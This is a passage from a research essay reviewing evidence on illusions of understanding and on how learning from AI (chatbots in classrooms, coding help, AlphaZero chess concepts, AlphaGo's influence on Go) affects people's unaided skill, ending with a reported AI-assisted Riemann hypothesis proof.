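Nguyen offers his account as a plausible hypothesis and says that it needs more empirical work. Research on physics teaching gives it some support. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) had 244 students watch a short explainer video, after which some worked on tasks that applied its content to new situations. Their measure of the illusion of understanding includes the mistaken belief that one needs no further teaching, which is close to Nguyen's signal to stop. The illusion was about two-thirds of a standard deviation smaller among students who did the tasks, and students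 who knew less physics beforehand were more prone to it. An earlier study by the same group found no difference between text and video explanations in how much students learned or thought they had understood, so the video format does not explain the illusion. The research shows that students held a belief that could lead them to stop studying, but not that they would have stopped.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists should ignore the feeling of understanding and judge their models by how well they predict. Nguyen thinks this may be right for long scientific projects but of little use to people making everyday decisions. Conceptual researchers have time for long projects, but they lack predictions to judge their ideas by. Nguyen notes that people reasoning about morality have no equivalent of a collapsing bridge to show them that a theory is bad, and the same is true of much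 of what alignment researchers argue about.

### The same words from a chatbot

*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment that kept the text the same and changed only its source. The researchers divided 102 university students into three groups and gave each group the same four questions. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had controlled in advance. Another group received the same answers directly, and the third received none. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

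The chatbot group showed the biggest gap between prediction and later self-rating. Given the doubts about falling ratings, that gap alone is weak evidence. But the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who had received the same texts directly. The experiment had only a hundred students, split into three groups, so the result needs repeating.

If the difference between the groups holds up, the prose can't explain it, because both groups read the same text. Meyers and colleagues mention a possible explanation, that people confuse having access to knowledge, for instance through a phone, with having the knowledge. A student who has just got an answer by asking may feel that they can call on it whenever they like, and so read it less carefully. Operating the chatbot may also have taken up attention that the other students gave to the text.

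A larger experiment looked at what happens when people see an AI's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions. Everyone had to consult an AI on each problem. Some saw only its answer, some saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and some saw the full reasoning and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. At the end, everyone guessed how many problems they had got right.

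| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Average guess at own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average time in minutes | 43 | 59 | 51 |

Contrary to what Fernandes and colleagues expected, seeing some reasoning did not help people solve the problems, and summaries did not help them judge how well they had done. People who saw summaries spent a quarter of an hour longer on the study than people who saw bare answers. They trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use, but they scored no better.

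The reasoning did not raise people's estimates of their own performance, since the average guess was close to eight in every group. Within each group, the guesses had little to do with the scores, with a correlation of about 0.1 or lower, too weak to distinguish from zero. People judged their answers to single problems slightly better, and were about five or six points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on a 100-point scale. People who found the AI more pleasant to use tended to overestimate themselves more, and Fernandes and colleagues think fluency may be the reason.

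The lower scores with full reasoning are harder to interpret. That group used a different, wordier model and was the only one that had to press a button to get the answer, so the length of the reasoning may not have caused the lower scores. The experiment is also less informative about correct texts than about AI assistance in general, because the researchers chose the problems so that the AI would get only five of the ten right. Participants kept the AI throughout, so the results only cover how well people judge their work while they have help. Learning trials with unaided tests are needed to measure what people can do once the help is gone.

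Other studies measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the kind of charts that data scientists use to explain a machine-learning model's predictions. Each participant saw charts with and without a plain-English explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.26. Understanding ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and most among people who had seen the fewest such charts before.

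Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of what participants understood. A rating doesn't show whether a participant could predict what the model would do with a new case, or would notice if an explanation misdescribed its chart. The larger gain among newcomers is especially hard to interpret. They had the most to learn, so they may really have learned the most, but in the physics study the students who knew the least were also the most likely to overrate their understanding.

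Chromik and colleagues had studied this five years earlier, with 40 people observed in person and 107 online workers. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan applications, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the estimate. The shading was based on Shapley values, which divide the difference between an applicant's estimate and the average estimate among the facts about that applicant.

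An explanation like this can be right about one applicant and still mislead people about the model. The model in the study combined the votes of 100 decision trees. In such a model, a fact such as education may matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another, depending on the other facts about them. Someone who has read 16 correct explanations may conclude that they know how the model works in general. When Chromik and colleagues examined their participants' understanding, the participants felt they understood less. The 0.35 points that Truss and colleagues found might or might not remain after a similar examination.

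### Illusions among scientists

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that scientists overrate the depth of their explanations too, and Shiffrin and colleagues, including the Keil of the zip experiment, have since collected examples. In one of them, from the 1690s, somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation in words of why it was right was wrong, and would have led to false answers in slightly different versions of the problem.

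Shiffrin and colleagues distinguish between comprehending a communication and understanding the thing it is about. One of their statistical examples makes the difference easy to see. It comes from Canadian data for 1971 to 1976 on the number of children per family:

| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

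On average, French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking families both in Quebec and in the other provinces, yet fewer in Canada as a whole. Both groups had smaller families in Quebec, where 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived, compared with 6.1% of the English-speaking ones. The national averages are weighted by those shares. French-speaking families therefore averaged 1.85 children nationally, close to their Quebec average of 1.80, while English-speaking families averaged 1.95, close to their average of 1.97 in the other provinces.

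Most people can follow this, and after a minute or two it seems obvious. Suppose they then read in a newspaper that one hospital has a higher death rate than another. A reader who understood the Canadian example will want to know whether the first hospital takes sicker patients, while one who only followed the arithmetic will avoid it. Both comprehended the explanation, and both may remember it as clear.

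Real understanding can also fade while the feeling of it stays. Shiffrin and colleagues observe that researchers usually have a reasonable grasp of their analysis when they submit a paper, but some years later often remember little beyond the conclusion. They may still think they understand the analysis, and design their next study on that assumption.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is less worried. He accepts that every explanation is incomplete but thinks scientists have good ways of finding out where theirs fail, such as building formal models and preregistering studies (committing to a plan before seeing the data). These are good remedies for people who have data, but a conceptual researcher can only sometimes build a formal model and has little to preregister.

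In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, Nicole Cruz (2026) argues that scientists who hand work to language models add avoidable illusions of understanding. Part of her case is that these models can't think, because they contradict themselves without detecting it, and that they are ill suited to problems that need new solutions. That part looks weaker now, because an OpenAI model had solved the open mathematical problems mentioned earlier by August, four months after she published.

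Cruz's argument about people would hold even if the machine were brilliant, because thinking improves with practice and declines without it. She considers the comparison with calculators, which probably made people worse at mental arithmetic but left society's understanding of arithmetic intact. Calculators follow exact rules that anyone can look up, whereas a language model may give a different answer each time, with sources that are hard to trace, and people use it for the critical thinking they would need to judge the answer. Cruz offers no new data, describes the existing studies as preliminary, and allows that some uses of these models may do no damage. She also says there are "no shortcuts to understanding", which is too strong if it means that explanations save no work. Ana took a very large shortcut when her friend told her Cantor's argument, although she still had to think about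 it.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett raised a similar concern about whole communities in their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Scientific knowledge is spread across many people, which makes it easy for each of them to overestimate how much they understand themselves. AI tools can make this worse, because people mistake good predictions for understanding and trust the experts who use the tools successfully. Messeri and Crockett also fear that researchers who all rely on AI will come to approach problems the same way, leaving fewer people likely to notice what the shared approach misses. The experiments with students and online workers don't test this argument about where science is heading.

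It does fit one of the illusions on Shiffrin and colleagues' list, in which people admit that they don't fully understand something but assume that the best experts do. They are right about zips, since somebody designs them. But there may be no such expert on an AI's analysis of agency. A researcher who finds a step in it slightly unclear can assume that a colleague understands it, and the colleague may be making the same assumption.

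## What can people do unaided after learning from an AI?

A test of whether someone has learned from an AI has to be taken without the AI, because a pupil can hand in perfect homework with a chatbot's help and know no more than before. Psychologists call what people can do during practice "performance" and the lasting change in what they can do "learning". Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that either can improve without the other. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes, often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly.

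Several teams have run randomised trials that end with an unaided test. People who had learned from an AI scored higher than the comparison group in some trials and lower in others. Most teams report the gap between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. If a group is 0.2 standard deviations ahead, its average member scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, instead of 50%.

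### Practising with the answers on hand

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam of similar problems with books and laptops closed. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, while others also had one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions, and was told to give hints without revealing the answer.

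Both versions raised scores on the practice problems, where pupils without a chatbot averaged 28 marks out of 100. The ordinary version added 14 marks (48%) and the hint-giving version added 36 (127%). On the exam, pupils who had practised without a chatbot averaged 32 marks. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored about five marks lower (17%), and those who had practised with the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without a chatbot.

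The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the pupils' poor exam results. The ordinary version made many: when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", which was also the pupils' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did no detectable harm to pupils' marks on the matching exam problem, though arithmetic slips, which were much rarer, may have done a little. If pupils had been studying the chatbot's solutions, bad reasoning should have taught them bad methods. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the chatbot as a crutch.

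The hint-giving version had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy. The hints are the likelier explanation, since the errors seem to have mattered little. Even so, the hints only prevented a loss. Pupils who had them did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook, though they believed they had done better.

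Adults can also get worse at solving problems unaided within 15 minutes of starting to use an AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In one, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had access to GPT-5 in a side panel, already loaded with each solution. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. Participants who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

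That comparison had a flaw. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group that could ask for the answers. They reran the experiment, this time excluding people based on a short test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer large enough to rule out chance. In the remaining experiment, people answered reading questions like those on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Those who had AI for the first five questions got 76% of the next three right, against 89% for those who worked alone throughout.

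Participants in these experiments may have done worse more because they tried less than because they understood less. Their pay didn't depend on how well they did, and they could skip problems without penalty. Answering five questions about one set of passages also teaches people little that would help them with the next set, so missed learning can hardly explain the decline in reading performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. They tested people only in the minutes after access to the AI ended, so nobody knows whether the reluctance would have worn off later that day.

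### Programmers with a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had new ideas to learn, because they had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chatbot capable of writing all the code. Straight afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on seven concepts behind the library. They had to answer questions about the concepts, work out what pieces of code did and find the errors in them.

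The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. That would put the typical AI user below about three-quarters of those who had worked alone. They didn't save much time, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, participants knew that a quiz was coming. But the researchers had also told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

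The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The result is directly relevant to usable understanding, which includes the ability to find errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

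| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

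The people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code learned the least, though they sent it between five and fifteen messages each, so a long conversation doesn't show that someone is learning. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything. These groups are very small, though, and the highest score in the table comes from a group of two. Programmers who ask good questions about code might also have done well on the quiz anyway.

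### The same facts from a summary

The pupils and programmers could have the AI make the product they had to hand in, whereas someone reading an AI's analysis of agency only has to take in the text. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) comes closer to the reader's situation. Its seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, compared people who learned about a topic from an AI's synthesis with people who learned through ordinary web search. Participants then wrote advice on the topic. Those who had used AI came away with shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same in both conditions.

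If the facts were the same, a lack of information can't explain why the people with summaries did worse. Melumad and Yun think these people did worse because they didn't find and combine sources themselves. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* adds that people who searched the web cared more about what they learned.

The evidence for shallowness comes largely from the advice participants wrote. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 readers, who didn't know how the writers had learned, found the AI users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. But people can write dull advice about something they understand well, particularly if they have no reason to try harder. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries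 leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

The comparison with web search also doesn't show how much of the problem is due to AI. A good encyclopedia article or an essay by a colleague spares the reader the same work of searching for information and combining it. To find out whether an AI's analysis teaches less than a human's, researchers would have to give people one or the other and test them both ways on the same questions.

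In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people problems in algebra or statistics, with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those with no help, but their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with the tutors' help. So people seem able to learn from explanations written by an AI, at least when the mathematics is standard.

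### Half an hour on gene editing

The trial that best addresses conceptual understanding found a gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college. Each student got one of three topics that most knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. They started with a short introductory text and had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in some rooms could use AI, with ChatGPT already open on the screen, while those in the other rooms had Google and Wikipedia.

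As soon as the time was up, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without any help. About a week later they came back, not knowing they would be tested again, and everyone answered ten questions and wrote another essay without AI. The questions covered facts and the mechanisms behind them. The essays were more demanding. A student whose topic was carbon capture, for example, might have to compare the technical, economic and political barriers to using it widely, decide which was the most serious, and defend the choice with examples. Such an essay is a fair test of whether people can use an idea, and it is closer to conceptual work than adding fractions is.

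On the immediate test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the score for students without AI had fallen to 50.0%, and the lead for those who had had access was 3.9 points. The students who had had access also wrote better second essays, by 0.24 standard deviations, with the largest improvement in the use of evidence and examples. However, they did not rate their own knowledge any higher than the other students rated theirs.

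The delayed gains are less certain than the immediate one. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the second test about 7% of the time, and a gap at least as large as the one between the essays about 8% of the time. However, students with AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out everyone who admitted to it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the delayed results don't have this problem. In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that 76% of the gain had lasted the week. Their October revision puts it at 54%, and neither figure is precise.

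The two groups of students spent about the same time overall, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes reviewed the ChatGPT conversations and found that 61% of the AI users had used it to help with their own work, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did some of each.

A week later, students who had asked the AI for explanations scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the test than students without AI. Those who had let the AI do the work scored 0.24 lower, and those who had done some of both scored 0.28 higher. The students who had let the AI do the work had handed in first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse than average.

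This pattern rests on very few people. About 70 students used the ChatGPT account, so the 9% who let it do the work were roughly six students. On the second test, none of the differences between these groups and the students without AI was statistically significant. The sorting is also uncertain. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes had put 32% of AI users, not 9%, in the group that let it do the work.

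### Who did the thinking?

The table shows the main results on a common scale. A minus sign means people who had used AI did worse than people who had worked without it.

| Trial | People in the comparison | When tested | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | nearly 1,000, over all three groups | same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | nearly 1,000, over all three groups | same session | −0.01 |
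| Shen and Tamkin, quiz | 52 | at once | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | at once | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions again | 585 | at once | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | at once | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes, test | 210 | at once | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, test | 205 | after a week | +0.21 |

(The figures for the Turkish pupils come from dividing the change in marks by the spread of marks in classes without a chatbot.)

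More of the results here are negative than positive, but the wider literature is more favorable. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and later tested them without it. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors. Fan reports a trial by Barcaui in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied traditionally. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet the minimum for statistical power.

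Most of these results would make sense if people learn by doing the thinking themselves, which an AI can either help with or do for them. The Turkish pupils and most of the people doing fractions asked for answers, while most of the Middlebury students asked for explanations.

Fan distinguishes between the interface people are given and the thinking they do while using it, which shows how much of this explanation is still unproven. Researchers can assign people a chatbot that only gives hints, but they can't control how people use it. One pupil may click through the hints without thinking, while another gets a full solution and checks every line. Fan counts three experiments that randomly assigned people to different interfaces or kinds of feedback, and none that randomly assigned how people thought. In the trials that compared answer-seekers with explanation-seekers, participants had chosen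 for themselves which to seek.

In Liu and colleagues' repeat of the fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Another 37 people had the AI on their screens but said they had never used it, and they solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had an AI. Since neither of these last two groups had any help, the 12-point difference between them can't be an effect of using AI. The people who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions, or more determined, than the average participant, though the three easy problems beforehand hadn't detected this. The same hidden difference may separate people who ask for hints from people who ask for answers, so the hints may not explain the higher scores.

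Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use partly avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same AI tool but only some were pushed to think for themselves, for example by a tutor that held back answers, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In four, the push raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a fifth, a more structured tutor taught people no more than ChatGPT did. The sixth fits the theory least well, because written advice on how to use the AI led students to paste in fewer questions, a desirable change, but their exam results did not improve.

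Deducting more points for help is another way to change what people do. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. For twenty minutes, some of them could give up points to have an AI reveal where one object belonged. Each reveal deducted 0.1 points for some people and 0.18 for others, assigned at random. People who lost 0.1 points asked for help about twice as often as those who lost 0.18.

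All three groups got faster at the puzzles over the session. In a last round without AI, people who had never had access to it correctly placed 1.95 more objects per minute than at the start. The improvement was 1.66 for those who had paid the higher price and 1.32 for those who had paid the lower one. These differences are too small to rule out chance, though their order matches the theory's prediction, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. Wu and colleagues also found that individuals who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. Once they accounted for this, the number of requests made no difference. Here too, people chose how long to work before asking, so the finding doesn't show that waiting longer caused the improvement.

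The trials differ in other ways that could explain part of the contrast. The Middlebury students knew they were supposed to learn, could win money for correct answers, and had a fixed 35 minutes, so an AI that saved them writing time left them more time to read. The programmers were told to hurry. The tests also differed. Solving equations and fractions is a skill built through practice, which people miss when an AI gives them the answers. Learning what CRISPR does depends more on reading and getting explanations, which chatbots are good at giving. So an AI might help people understand a new concept without giving them enough practice in using it.

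### From students to researchers

A researcher who reads an AI's analysis of agency cares more about the subject than someone paid $3.40 to do fractions online, and knows far more than most of the people in these trials. It is hard to say how much that knowledge helps. Fan treats being a learner as relative to a subject, so an experienced programmer using a new library is a learner. By that standard, a machine learning specialist who is confused about agency is a learner too.

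A little evidence suggests that experience helps. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI to help them draft. Senior lawyers' unaided work improved afterwards, but junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see why the AI's draft was good because they already knew what a draft has to achieve. Researchers may benefit similarly, but probably only where an analysis builds on ideas they have already mastered.

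The strongest reason to doubt that the trials apply to researchers is the difference in motivation. Paid participants had an incentive to take the quickest route, while a researcher who wants to understand something will usually ask for reasons. But researchers have deadlines too. Someone who needs a definition of deception by Friday for a benchmark is in much the same position as the programmer who needs working code. They can take the AI's definition, run the experiment and get a result without thinking about the concept.

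In the Middlebury trial, the students with AI spent less of their time writing and still learned more, so good explanations can make up for some of the learning lost by writing less. But these students still did most of the writing themselves. A program that detects AI-written text attributed about 29% of their first essays to AI. The students whose advantage had gone a week later were the few who had AI do nearly all of their writing. People who only read analyses written by AI would be in a position much closer to that of those few students than to that of the average student with AI.

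AI systems have also changed since these trials. The pupils used GPT-4, the programmers and undergraduates used GPT-4o, and even GPT-5 is well behind current models. A better model makes fewer mistakes and can probably explain more clearly. But users then encounter fewer errors, and the programmers without AI seem to have learned a good deal from their own errors. The losses could therefore shrink or grow with newer models, and we can't tell which from the old results.

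The biggest obstacle to applying these findings to conceptual research is their subject matter. Carbon capture and CRISPR have textbook explanations, and the people who wrote the tests knew the answers. Nobody in these trials had to judge an explanation that might be wrong about a question with no agreed answer. A researcher using an AI's account of "reasoning about the real world" has to do that for every new case, such as the delivery-planning program in the earlier example. The programmers' quiz came closest because it included questions that required finding faults in unfamiliar code, though these still had known answers. The AI users fell furthest behind on those questions.

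## Have experts taken over ideas that AI systems found?

Grandmasters and research mathematicians know their subjects far better than the people in those trials knew theirs, and they are curious without being paid to be. They have also had plenty to learn from, since programs overtook people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016, and in 2026 AI systems began settling some of the most famous problems in mathematics. All three fields have good ways to check whether the machine is right, so experts can concentrate on understanding what it has found.

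### Teaching grandmasters without words

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. It plays better than any person, but it doesn't explain its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach those ideas to some of the world's best players. They published a revised account, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

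AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to follow possible lines of play many moves ahead. The search ends with one line that the program rates best and others that it rates lower. For each position along the way, the network also produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to another list of the same length, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written *v · z*, then measures how strongly the idea is present in a position. If the idea is the reason for preferring one line to another, it should be more present at every step of the better line:

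*v · z*(best line, step *t*) ≥ *v · z*(worse line, step *t*), for every *t*

For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so a computer looks for the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. If AlphaZero keeps choosing lines that give its pieces more room, the resulting *v* would probably measure something like room, although nobody had told the computer to look for it.

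Most of the lists are useless for teaching, because they stand for something every player knows or fit only a single position. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues took positions where two versions of the program, one of them 75 rating points stronger, disagreed about the best move. To check whether each idea could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for that idea, trained it on some example positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the ideas. The last filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept an idea only if it showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's. It removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas.

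An idea can pass this last filter even if a human player has had it before. Schut and colleagues accept that the ideas may closely resemble familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage.

Their pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first round, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four ideas. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

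| Grandmaster (anonymous) | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 first, and retreats it to e3 when Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis, solved none of the four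 puzzles on this idea in the first round and two of four in the third.

Another idea, that control of space can matter more than material, did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed a fine point of the plan behind it. In the third round, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could then try to keep extra material. As with Ben's answer about the even numbers, the player had understood less than the first correct move suggested.

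Scores rose for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But by the usual formula, whole-number scores that change in those proportions can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain is probably real but less certain than the reported figures suggest, and Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept.

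The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. All the puzzles have surprising answers, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for hidden ideas anyway. When they trained the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions as a control, to see how much it gained from general practice, but they made no such comparison with people.

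The grandmasters never read a description of the ideas, which Schut and colleagues found hard to describe well. They had to work out each idea from what a few examples had in common, so smooth prose could not make an idea seem clearer than it was. The study also tested only part of usable understanding, because the grandmasters applied the ideas to new positions but nobody asked them to say what the ideas were.

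The grandmasters didn't always trust what they had learned. In the third round, Schut and colleagues often found that a player had mentioned AlphaZero's move in written comments but then chosen a different one. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate how much the grandmasters had learned.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 another Google DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. The 37th move of the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Strong programs became freely available in 2017. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes them as ubiquitous in serious study, both as tutors and for reviewing games.

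Professional Go players compete without AI help, so their games are a very large test of what they can do unaided. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

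Players also became more original. Almost every game includes a move that produces a sequence nobody has played before, and after 2016 this move came earlier. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were worse than familiar ones by 0.61 points on Shin and colleagues' index of quality, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues found that memorising the program's moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21, which leaves little to memorise. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line.

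Players could still be copying AI more loosely. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second, or another program's first choice, and a player can pick up a habit without knowing what it is good for. *Hybrid social learning* gives copying more weight, citing research that replayed 300 years of human games and found that people's moves increasingly matched those of a modern program, with a steep rise since 2017. The paper suggests that people copy the AI's solutions and keep them.

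Both findings make sense if players adopted some of the programs' openings and also played better in the unfamiliar positions that followed. Rote learning explains the adopted openings but not the better play afterwards. To judge a position that neither you nor your teacher has seen, you need something more general than a list of moves, even if you can't put it into words.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean professionals with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those who had no access because they were doing military service did not. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than the timing alone, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise. The article also reports that the quality of play rose by over half a percentage point within a year of the first free program, and that the gain levelled off at about two points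 in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Go players had some advantages over people who read an AI's essay. They could ask a program about any move they liked, including the one they had wanted to play, and see what would go wrong. Schut and colleagues suggest giving grandmasters the same opportunity. Losing to a machine also gave the players a strong reason to keep asking, whereas a smooth explanation may lead readers to believe they can stop thinking. Lee said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and that he had to study more.

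### A theorem without a reason

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates wonders whether his field has now had its Move 37. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

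On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper. The code runs to 17 million lines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half.

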